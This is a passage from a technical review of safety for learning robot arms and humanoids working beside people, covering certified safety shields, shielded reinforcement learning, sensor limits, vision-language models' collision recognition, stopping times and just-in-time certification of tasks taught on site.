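The argument holds for any policy, however unsafe its commands are. The fallback also handles cases where a control barrier function filter finds no permitted command.

The proof does depend on assumptions about people, sensors and the arm:

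- No body part moves faster than a set speed. Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s, while a later version of the shield uses 1.6 m/s, and both cite the same standard. Over the 0.53 s that the taught arm needs to stop, the difference amounts to 21 cm.
- The sensors measure every body part within a known error and delay.
- The arm follows its planned motion, including the braking, exactly or within a known error.
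- An arm at rest is harmless. A worker can still walk into it, and the proof counts that contact as safe. This would be wrong if the stopped gripper held a hot part.

If the sensors or brakes fail to meet these assumptions, the arm can hit someone even though every check passed.

### An arm that learned with the shield running

Thumm and Althoff describe their system as the first provably safe control of a robot arm by deep reinforcement learning in human environments. They tested it in simulation, where a six-jointed arm on a table had to reach a target while a simulated person, animated from a motion-capture recording, walked up and used a wrench. The policy's inputs included the positions of the person's head and wrists. Each learner practised for 6,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds.

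In the first experiment, the person sometimes blocked the random targets. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a dangerous collision from about 20% to zero. By the end of training, both the shielded and unshielded arms reached the target in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the recorded person walked into it while it was stationary. In the other 25%, it ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

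In the second experiment, where the person blocked the shortest path, the unshielded arm kept colliding in about 25% of episodes and never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person without a dangerous collision. The unshielded arm probably failed because collisions ended the episode, so it seldom got far enough to discover that a longer path worked.

The two researchers also tried to improve the unshielded arm's training with a large collision penalty and with up to 250 decisions a second, but neither helped. They left these results out of the paper, so it is hard to judge how thoroughly they searched for a penalty that worked. The basic reward was also poorly suited to teaching the arm to avoid people, because it subtracted 1 for every step and nothing extra for a collision, which can favour colliding early. A well-tuned penalty might have made the unshielded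 arm compare better with the shielded one, but it would not have guaranteed safety.

The proof rules out dangerous collisions when its assumptions hold, as they can in a simulator. The absence of such collisions therefore shows that the software worked, but it is weaker evidence that a real worker would be safe. Every episode also used the same recording, shifted by up to 20 cm in each direction and by up to one second in time.

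### Permitting slow contact

A shield that requires a full stop before any possible contact would prevent the bench arm from placing a part in the worker's hand. The SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed from the 2022 version, permits contact if the arm is slow enough. It still adds a braking manoeuvre to each short motion, but where the arm's region overlaps a body part's region, it requires only that the arm's kinetic energy be below the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.

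Sharp tools have much lower energy limits for a clamped hand than for a free one, so the shield needs to know whether clamping is possible. It rules out clamping against a surface, such as the bench, if at least one of these conditions is met:

- The body part cannot reach the surface in the time considered.
- The gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part. The shield takes the width from a table of body measurements, using a value that 95% of people do not exceed.
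- Every point on the robot's link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point would not be enough, because one end of a link can rise from the bench while the other swings down onto a hand.

The shield runs similar tests for clamping between two links of the arm. If the arm could trap two hands on top of each other, the shield adds the hands' widths and applies the lower of their limits. When it cannot rule out clamping, it uses the limit for a clamped body part.

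When holding a screwdriver, the bench arm would therefore have to slow to 0.10 m/s only where the tip could pin a hand against a surface. The integrator has to give the shield the positions of the bench, walls and other surfaces that someone could be trapped against.

### How much work the arm gets done

To compare the SARA shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six participants working in the robot's workspace while the robot stood still. Each participant spent three minutes on each of five tasks (stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules), which gave 30 trials. The team then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two points on the table under each method, and measured how much of its path the arm completed compared with one that ignored people.

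| Method | Path completed, blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Dynamic monitoring, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield without the clamping test | 82.3% |
| Limit based on reflected mass, assuming a still person | 83.4% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

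In a shift where an arm that ignored people would make 960 trips, it would make about 65 with the fixed zone, 568 with dynamic monitoring and 889 with the SARA shield. With sharp tools, the arm completed 92.5% of the path under the SARA shield, almost the same as without them.

The fixed zone did badly because the participants were working inside it nearly all the time. A worker who visited the robot occasionally would interrupt it far less. The zone was also small, since Svarny and colleagues added the arm's reach to the same 1.17 m when they measured from the base.

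The reported improvement from 82.3% to 92.6% with the clamping test is harder to explain for blunt tools. The team's energy limits for these tools are identical for clamped and free contact, so classifying the contact should not affect the arm's speed, and the improvement must have some other cause. Even without the clamping test, the shield completed far more of the path than dynamic monitoring did, so that comparison still holds.

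People might behave differently beside a moving robot, so the team also tested the SARA shield and dynamic monitoring on a real arm while a person did the same kinds of task. With the limits for a sharp corner, the arm completed 93.7% of its path under the SARA shield and 55.9% under dynamic monitoring, close to the simulated results. Under the SARA shield, the arm barely slowed between pick-up points and kept moving at a safe speed where clamping was possible, whereas under dynamic monitoring it had to stop there and wait for the person to leave.

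### Measuring the contacts

Thumm and colleagues then checked whether the real arm stayed within its limits when it hit something. To test clamping, they drove it into a certified force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. For sharp tools, they had to derive the force limits from the energy limits, which gives about 55 N for a hand struck by a sharp corner.

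To test free contact, the team had the arm strike a pendulum that weighed between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and used the height of its swing to calculate the energy it received. In all 145 contacts, across five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 J, the pendulum's energy stayed below the limit.

The pendulum test is weaker evidence than the force measurements. A pendulum receives at most the energy the arm had, and less if some of that energy turns into heat or vibration, so a low swing doesn't prove that the arm was below the limit. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, which the team takes as a sign that the collisions were not elastic. The test still shows that a freely moving object received no more energy than the limit allows.

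Both tests support the claim that the shield enforces its limits, but they cannot show that the limits prevent injury. That claim depends on the experiments with volunteers and animal tissue on which the limits are based. The team used software to place the simulated body part at the point of contact, so the tests did not include detecting a real hand.

### Shielding a policy learned from demonstrations

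Many current policies output a batch of actions at a time, but earlier shields accepted only a single target at which the arm would come to rest, so the arm either paused at every action or skipped some. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, joined each batch into one continuous motion and checked it up to 1,000 times a second. In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 28 percentage points.

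The team tested the method on a real Franka arm with three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some of them, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. They used a policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task for all three, and a vision-language-action model for the handover. They made 30 attempts for each combination of model and task, with and without the shield. For the feeding task they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person only for a demonstration. The energy limit near the eye was 0.001 J, which the bench arm would exceed at just over 2 cm/s.

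| Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 79% | 80% |
| Successful attempts with no violation | 0% | 80% |
| Share of time in violation | 56% | 0% |

A violation means that the arm moved too fast for where the person could have been, which happens much more often than the arm hitting them. The result still shows that none of the policies learned safe behaviour from demonstrations alone, and that protecting the person did not make the arm less successful.

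Römer and colleagues attribute this to braking along the intended path. A filter that pushes the arm aside can move it to a position that no demonstration covered, and the policy may not recover. The team also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that slowing the arm would not create a situation unfamiliar to the policy. In the sorting task, the shielded arm succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 43% for an arm with a control barrier function filter that steered it away from the person. A barrier filter that mainly slows the arm along its path, like one of Parma and colleagues' controllers, would probably disturb the policy less.

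Braking along the path can get the arm stuck. If a worker leaves a toolbox in the way, the arm stops in front of it and stays there until the policy produces another route. The team leaves handling such obstacles to future work.

### Learning behind a shield

A shield that runs during training changes what the robot learns from. Suppose the bench arm is 1 m from a worker and the shield limits it to 0.86 m/s. Commands of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s then all produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so the robot can't learn from them that 1 m/s was the closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing.

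The policy may also come to rely on the shield. If the arm always brakes in time, the only consequence of rushing towards the worker is a delay. The policy still learns something from that delay. In Thumm and colleagues' 2023 experiment, interventions fell from as much as 7.5% of steps early in training to 2.5%, even though the policy was not penalised for them.

Several studies have found that a filter can speed up learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to steer a drifting car. The filter corrected the policy heavily at first and less as it improved, and training took less time than without the filter.

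*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the performance a robot finally reaches. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy gets as much reward with the filter as without it. No filtered policy can do better, because it is also safe. A robot that learns the best policy with the filter on has therefore learned the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards.

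They tested this with a simulated car. One of their filters resembles the shield, since it simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and checks that the car comes safely to rest. It prevented every violation in two tasks, each repeated five times. In the first task, the car earned more reward for driving fast around a circle close to a wall, and the filter made learning much faster because the car spent less of its practice crashing. In the second, the car had to reach a goal among pillars that were often not in its way, and the filter made little difference to learning speed. The bench arm's task resembles the first, because its reward also favours speed close to something it must not hit.

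However, the theorem does not fully apply to the bench arm. It assumes a perfect filter, but the SARA shield stops the arm even where swerving would be safe, and it deliberately overestimates the space people could occupy. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds the same way throughout training, but workers may move differently as they get used to the robot. It does not cover how long learning takes.

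*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) is the most direct test bed for these questions. It offers eight simulated tasks with a built-in shield, seven robot models, and simulated people whose movements follow motion-capture recordings. If the person has to wait for the robot, the simulation varies the recording slightly until the robot has done its part. The shield makes 25 checks per action. For most tasks it stops the arm before any contact, and for handovers it slows the arm to 5 mm/s.

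The team trained policies on six of the tasks. The policies could reach a target and pick and place objects, and had partial success at lifting a board with a person and handing an object to a person. They failed to take an object from a person or stack blocks with one. When the reward also favoured actions like those of a hand-written controller, the policy succeeded in nearly 100% of pick-and-place attempts and outperformed that controller. In the lifting task, policies trained on seven recordings did only slightly worse on two recordings not used in training.

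Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. The shield may also have contributed, because at 5 mm/s a gripper takes 2 seconds to cover the last centimetre to a hand. They trained no policies without the shield, so the benchmark results do not yet show how much it helps or hinders learning.

Two papers from autumn 2026 add evidence for training a robot with the filter it will later use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter in place. The policy adapted to the filter without an extra reward term. In simulation, it had a higher win rate than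 eight rival methods, and they also tested it on a real robot against a human opponent.

*FAITH* (2026) reports that task performance fell without that adaptation, when the policy's actions did not pass through the filter during training. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy produced more unsafe actions, which made the filter harder to train. A shield that calculates reachable sets would not have this training problem, because it does not learn from the policy's actions.

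Training with a shield therefore makes it harder to remove the shield safely later. The bench arm may learn an efficient delivery that is safe only because the shield slows the arm near the worker's hands. If someone later switches the shield off, or the cameras lose sight of the worker, the policy may send the gripper towards the bench at 2 m/s.

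## Detecting people and stopping in time

A filter can protect the worker at the bench only if the sensors detect them, the errors in position and timing stay within known bounds, and stopping makes the robot harmless. An error in the worker's measured position adds directly to the separation the arm needs. Delay also adds to it: if the arm moves towards the worker at 2 m/s while the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, each extra 0.1 s adds 36 cm.

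### What each sensor measures

A light curtain detects that something has interrupted a beam, but not the object's position or speed. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put one across the open side of a robot cell. It responds in 11 ms, during which a walking person covers less than 2 cm. Beam spacing has a larger effect on how far the curtain must be from the hazard. Under the standard for placing such equipment, a curtain that detects only objects at least 30 mm thick must stand 128 mm further away than one that detects a 14 mm finger.

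A laser scanner sweeps a beam through a plane and measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, so it misses a hand that reaches over the plane. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, add that hidden areas and complicated surroundings make its measurements less reliable in tight workspaces.

Depth cameras measure the distance to every visible surface, which gives a filter the three-dimensional shape of the scene. But on Kim and colleagues' workstation, the depth readings for thin or reflective parts were so noisy that the team guided the arms with the colour images alone. Motion capture is far more precise, but it cannot track people who walk past a bench without wearing markers.

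Some of these sensors come in safety-rated versions, which monitor themselves and trigger a stop if they develop a fault.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses | Safety-rated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Whether something has crossed a plane | Anyone already past the plane | Common |
| Laser scanner | Distance to surfaces in one plane | Hands above the plane, people behind objects | Common |
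| Depth camera | Distance to all visible surfaces | People behind objects, thin or shiny parts | Some, but not ordinary research cameras |
| Motion capture | Positions of marked body parts | People without markers, hidden markers | Mainly a laboratory reference |

The sensors with the longest track record in safety systems therefore give a filter the least information. A light curtain can stop the bench arm when the worker arrives, but it cannot measure the position of the worker's left hand, which the shield needs from then on.

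### Recognising a collision before it happens

Vision-language models interpret images and text together, and developers increasingly use them to help robots interpret scenes. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests whether such models recognise collisions. It uses 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot followed a walking person around a home or moved objects alongside a person. The simulator recorded every contact, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgement.

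Each model received images from three moments in an episode. For one set of 450 clips, it had to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. For another 450, it had to decide which kind of collision, if any, was about to happen. Each set contained equal numbers of the three answers, so random guessing would score 33%. The harmless clips included near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 m of the person but touched nothing.

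The following results are for colour images from all four cameras, two of which watched the scene from outside:

| Observer | Correct about the present | Correct about the next moments | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.7% | 50.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.6% | 41.1% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 75.3% | 76.0% | 22.2% |

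Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was no better at recognising collisions. On average, the models recognised 39% of contacts with the person and 21% of contacts with the surroundings. They gave a correct warning in 57% of the clips in which the robot was about to hit the person.

In one clip, a wall filled the gripper camera's view, but the model ruled out a collision because the robot's body was behind the camera. In about half the errors on imminent collisions with furniture or walls, the models warned about the person instead. Adding depth images did not reliably help, probably because the input did not connect those distances to the outline of the robot's body. Adding a map of the robot's and the person's paths cut false alarms to between 6% and 34%, but made the models worse at recognising contact that was already happening.

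Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 100 clips of real people walking near a mobile robot and checked its answers against motion capture. It was right 52% of the time about whether the robot was already within 1 m of someone, which is no better than chance. Its answers agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measurements. The errors therefore came from misjudging distance, not from drawing the wrong conclusion from its estimates.

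The test is limited because three still images contain less information than video and only one expert supplied the human score. That expert was also wrong about a quarter of the time, so some collisions were hard for anyone to see. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Better recognition would still leave too little time to stop. The clips that called for a warning about the person ended between 0.17 and 0.67 s before contact, but the bench arm needs 0.96 s to react and stop from 2 m/s. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that any safety check can reach a correct decision too late if the computation takes too long.

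### Hazards that geometry misses

Safety also depends on what the robot is carrying, which even a perfect distance measurement would not include. A filter that checks only positions and speeds applies the same limits to a cup of boiling water as to a cup of cold water, so an arm that stays within 0.48 m/s can still spill boiling water on the worker's hand. The shield has lower energy limits for sharp objects, but it can apply them only after the object has been identified as sharp.

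Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of danger in *HazardArena*, using pairs of simulated tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that need the same motion. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The team trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe tasks, then gave them both the safe and the dangerous instructions.

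The best model, π₀, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached at least the point just before the harm would occur in 61% of the dangerous runs, so about four in ten of its failures on dangerous tasks were near-completions, not refusals. Training that made the models better at the safe tasks also made them better at the dangerous ones.

A real Franka arm gave similar results in 100 trials of each instruction. On average, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When it had to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89% for safe tasks and 82% for dangerous ones.

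Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first added demonstrations in which the arm approaches the object but turns back before causing harm. On the real arm, this cut the completion rate for dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4% and left the rate for safe tasks almost unchanged. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mainly in pairs that look alike, which suggests that the models had partly learned superficial cues. They might therefore miss a hazard unlike any in the added demonstrations.

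The other remedy was a separate vision-language model that could make the arm hold still. It caught every electrical and fire hazard and 93% of the dangers to people, but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a ring. It also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

This judge relied heavily on the wording of the instruction, detecting 92% of hazards from the text alone but only 24% from the images alone. That would be a weakness at the bench, where someone might ask the robot for the next part without mentioning that the part is a blade.

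### The dispute over learned perception

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes one side of a current dispute, which holds that protection belongs in a separate channel simple enough to certify. A light curtain responds when something interrupts its beams, so it can detect a worker who is crouching, carrying a box or standing in poor light without having to recognise a person. Engineers can also calculate how often such a channel will fail. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop design with about seven dangerous failures in a billion hours of operation. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a neural network whose errors depend on the scene.

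Keeping the safeguards independent of the learned policy also helps when a robot keeps learning. Retraining the policy may change every motion the bench arm makes, but the light curtain and the power switch still work as before.

The opposing argument is that a simple channel cannot recognise every hazard. A light curtain responds the same way to a worker's hand and a passing trolley, whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. It can only stop the arm, whereas a policy that predicts that a worker will reach across the bench could move the arm along another route.

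*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a version of this argument from Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data. Cass describes homes full of children, pets and half-hidden objects, and wants robots to learn continually from their failures. In this view, a robot that has to fall back on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. iMerit has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about late intervention is sound.

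Each side is right about a different task. The evidence favours using a certified channel to enforce speed and distance limits, because even the best vision-language models in Wang and colleagues' test misjudged distance badly. But a sensor that measures only distance cannot identify hazards such as boiling water.

One way to combine them is to let learned perception add caution but never remove it. The arm slows down if the network detects a blade, and the certified speed limit still applies if the network misses it. A false alarm only delays the task. Ding and colleagues took this approach with a laser sensor that stops their robot near obstacles. They left the sensor out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

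A certified speed limit still cannot prevent a burn from a hot object, so an integrator would have to cover or insulate the object, or treat every load as if it were hot.

Learned perception can also relax a limit, for example by keeping an arm running where a simpler sensor would have stopped it. This saves more time, but if the system misses a person, the limit no longer protects them.

### A learned monitor on a production line

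In April 2026, Kim and colleagues at the robot maker Neuromeka described a system of this riskier kind. Two unfenced arms on an electric-motor line in Korea inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes. They finished 108 motors, and 322 of the 324 soldering operations succeeded. Workers approached every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts or collect motors.

A laser sensor scanned the station in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network used the scans to predict which 5 cm cubes of space contained something other than the robot. The arms stopped if more than 0.1% of the inner zone was occupied, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone was. The outer zone extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table.

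The monitor increased production time by an estimated 9%, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the arms whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table. The team calculated both figures by replaying recordings from the production of ten motors. The figures are good evidence that the monitor causes fewer needless stops, but the team did not measure how often it missed a person.

That figure would be useful because the network's training data included no real people. It learned from simulated boxes moving around a model of the station, and from just over seven minutes of real scans with nobody present, which reduce false alarms from cables and tubing. The threshold also leaves little margin for small body parts. The inner zone contains about 8,900 cubes, and the arms stop only when at least nine are occupied, but a flat hand fills roughly eight.

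The team added a second layer of protection by checking the energy of a possible collision. At the reduced speed, the faster arm carried at most 0.295 J, below the 0.49 J limit for a blunt impact on the hand. But if the monitor misses the worker, the arm stays at full speed and would carry 0.295 ÷ 0.7², or 0.60 J, which exceeds the limit. The energy check therefore depends on the monitor it is meant to back up, although the arms also stop when they detect a collision.

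Even at the reduced speed, an impact would exceed the 0.11 J limit for the face. Kim and colleagues consider an impact to the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who leans over the table could bring their head that low. Slowing the arms to 43% of normal speed would meet the limit. The calculation also assumes blunt contact, although one of the arms holds a hot soldering iron.

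Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. A certified scanner with a smaller stop zone could provide the certified protection it lacks, provided the arms could stop within that zone.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop safely without power. A safety controller switches off the motors, and brakes hold the arm in place even if its software has crashed. Engineers call this a passive safe state because nothing has to keep working to maintain it.

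Stopping is sometimes the wrong response, even for an arm. If the gripper has pinned a finger to the bench, freezing keeps the finger trapped. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams have to define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing permission to move triggers the correct response.

A humanoid stays upright only while its motors and balancing software work. If a 35 kg robot loses power and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 J, more than a hundred times the 1.6 J limit for an impact on the chest. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the robot could still injure them badly.

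In August 2026, Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, published a feasibility study of this problem. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry small cubes in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 m. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and the light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a wireless message to the robot, whose own software then had to bring it to a balanced halt. The team broke the response into stages:

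| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller receives the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off of up to 192 ms |
| Robot processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms |

The team puts the worst case at about 1.1 s, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.8 m. That total includes the 39 ms measured for the wireless message, but if the message fails and the robot waits for the full 192 ms cut-off, the total rises to about 1.27 s and the distance to 2.0 m. Either distance exceeds the shorter side of the cell, so the curtain might have to stand well outside the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which adds to the distance.

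Sensing and communication take at most a tenth of a second in normal operation, so faster sensors would help little. Halting takes the longest, and how long depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to complete the step first. Braking too hard can make the robot fall, so a slower stop is sometimes safer.

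To test what happens when communication fails, the team cut the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 s and stayed upright. With so few trials, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%. The team left measurements of stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

Established methods can assess the light curtain, the controller and the wireless link. They can't yet assess the most important part, the robot's onboard computer and balancing software, because the computer is not safety-rated and nobody knows how often the software fails. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole system is certifiable. They also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. The monitor could prevent some falls, but it only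 estimates a probability and can't guarantee a safe stop.

### Agility's Digit 5

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company says that the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. A software-based safety system controls this response, and the robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

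*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This could partly make up for the lack of a passive safe state, since a kneeling robot would not fall as far if it lost power. But the robot has to keep its balance on the way down, and the time it takes to kneel would count towards the stopping time.

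These are the company's claims about its design, and Claims Journal mentions no certificate or independent test to support them. The report also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a greater risk near people than similar wheeled robots. Ding and colleagues found that industrial humanoids had no dedicated safety standard, and Koetsier wrote in October that the rules for working without fences were far from ready. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described Digit 5 as in development.

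Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. But its earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about how safely a Digit would stop beside a person.

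## Assuring a task learned on site

An integrator normally assesses the risks of a robot's task and installs the safeguards before handing over the installation. A worker can teach the robot another task months after the integrator has left. In 2014, Eder and colleagues argued that the usual assessment can't cover such a task.

### An assessment that needs a finished task

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

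1. A risk assessment under the industrial standards covers a particular task. It needs the hardware, software, workplace and task in their final form before the robot enters service.
2. A robot that people teach on site acquires new tasks after it enters service.
3. The learned motion can differ from the demonstration, so a safe demonstration does not show that the learned motion is safe.
4. Someone therefore has to assess each new task once the robot has learned it, or part of the assurance has to move to run time, when the robot is working.

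Eder and colleagues wrote about a draft of ISO/TS 15066, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still requires validation of the whole application. The draft also relied on experts to identify the hazards, but in on-site teaching the task is defined by the worker, who is also the person at risk.

Repeating the assessment for every task would be slow. Force measurements alone can take more than five hours per task, or more than ten hours a week for two new tasks. A worker would also have no standard procedure to follow. In *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*, Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre (2020) reviewed research on collaborative robots and found that it often does not make clear how designers should use a list of hazards to choose safeguards.

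### The pendulum robot

A learned motion can differ from its demonstration, as it did with Atkeson and Schaal's pendulum robot, whose hand moved quite differently from its teacher's. In *Robot Learning From Demonstration*, they describe how the arm learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts. A planner then used both to compute a policy.

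Eder and colleagues conclude that the safety assessment may need to be repeated for the learned motion, even if every demonstrated action was safe. They expect the learned motion to differ more from the demonstration when the teacher's body is less like the robot's.

The argument depends only on the fact that the motions can differ, which a single experiment is enough to show. The experiment doesn't show how often they differ by enough to matter. The bench arm's teacher guides the arm itself, so the difference between the teacher's body and the robot's has little effect. But learning from rewards later doubles the arm's speed, which raises the required separation from 1.16 m to 2.60 m.

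### Just-in-time certification

Eder and colleagues took their proposed solution from the computer scientist John Rushby. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) explains that a certification consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the bench arm, a claim might be that no impact on a clamped hand exceeds 0.49 J. The evidence would include force measurements, and the argument would consist of the reasons those measurements cover every delivery.

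A certifier would check a system with only one configuration by comparing that configuration with the requirements. Rushby proposes automating this check and running it once the final configuration is known, which may be at installation or during operation. The check then has to cover only the behaviour the system is about to adopt, not every behaviour it could adopt. A program can also generate a monitor from the safety requirements to block any action that violates them.

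Rushby suggests that such checks could be more credible than checks at design time because they need to consider only the states reachable from the current one, perhaps only for a short time ahead. The shield does this when it checks the next few milliseconds of motion and the stop that would follow.

Only automated calculations can move to run time, however. A program can calculate the permitted speed from the mass and the energy limit, but a person has to judge beforehand which tools count as sharp. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) therefore proposes moving only some of the responsibility for certification to run time.

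The calculation also needs correct information from the other components. Rushby proposes that each sensor report an interval in which the true value lies, and that a program combine the intervals. With three sensors, the method can tolerate one faulty sensor. Suppose the intervals for the worker's distance are 0.90 to 1.10 m, 0.95 to 1.15 m, and 1.40 to 1.60 m. If at most one is wrong, the true distance lies where at least two intervals overlap, between 0.95 and 1.10 m. The controller should use 0.95 m, the shortest distance in that range.

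Neither Rushby nor Eder and colleagues built such a system for a robot that learns tasks. Their papers make a good case for trying it but offer no evidence of how much of an assessment a program could take over.

### Whether a certified filter is enough

The shield is a certified filter whose proof holds for any policy, so it might seem enough for engineers to assess it once and then let the worker teach the robot anything.

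That is correct if only the policy changes. But the filter calculates its limits from information about the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings, and a new task can make that information wrong. The following table shows what happens at the bench if nobody updates the filter:

| What the new task changes | What the filter still assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The arm carries a screwdriver | A blunt object, with a limit of 0.49 J | The tip can deliver almost 25 times its 0.02 J limit to a clamped hand |
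| The arm carries a blunt 3 kg casting | A reflected mass of 4.26 kg | The arm delivers 0.84 J to a clamped hand at 0.48 m/s, 70% above the limit |
| A rod sticks out 40 cm beyond the gripper | The arm ends at the gripper | A person walking in at 1.6 m/s meets the rod while it is still moving at 0.50 m/s |
| A vice stands where the arm delivers a sharp tool | No surface that could trap a hand | The arm moves at 0.42 m/s, where the limit for a clamped hand is 0.10 m/s |

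The figures in the row for the rod are for an arm that moves towards the person at 1 m/s and starts to react when the gripper is 1.16 m away. A heavy workpiece could also make the arm slower to stop. If the casting reduced the arm's deceleration from 2.33 to 1.5 m/s², the required separation at 1 m/s would rise from 1.16 to 1.66 m.

Rushby describes a similar problem in aircraft. A jet engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, because the thrust could blow the doors off. Engineers could not find this requirement by studying only the data that the engine and reverser controllers exchange, since the engine and the doors affect each other physically. At the bench, the policy and the filter also affect each other physically, through the screwdriver.

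The objection therefore holds within fixed limits. A manufacturer could certify the filter for a list of tools, a maximum load and a known set of surfaces, and the worker could then retrain the policy freely as long as the task stayed within those limits. For a new task, only those items would need checking, and some of the checks could be automatic. The arm could weigh its load, and a coded holder could identify the tool.

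The filter could instead assume the worst case for every tool, a sharp corner and a 3 kg load. The bench arm would then have to slow to 0.07 m/s wherever it could trap a hand. It could carry any tool up to 3 kg, but the last 10 cm of each delivery would take 1.3 seconds.

### What a safety case contains

The case for letting a worker retrain the arm needs to be written down so others can examine it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The guidance divides the work on a learned component into six stages, and developers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

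Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted these stages to reinforcement learning. For the bench arm, they might look like this:

| Stage | What it produces | Example for the bench arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | No impact above 0.49 J on a clamped hand |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | At most 0.48 m/s wherever the arm could trap a hand |
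| Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and verification | Practice with simulated workers who sit, lean and reach |
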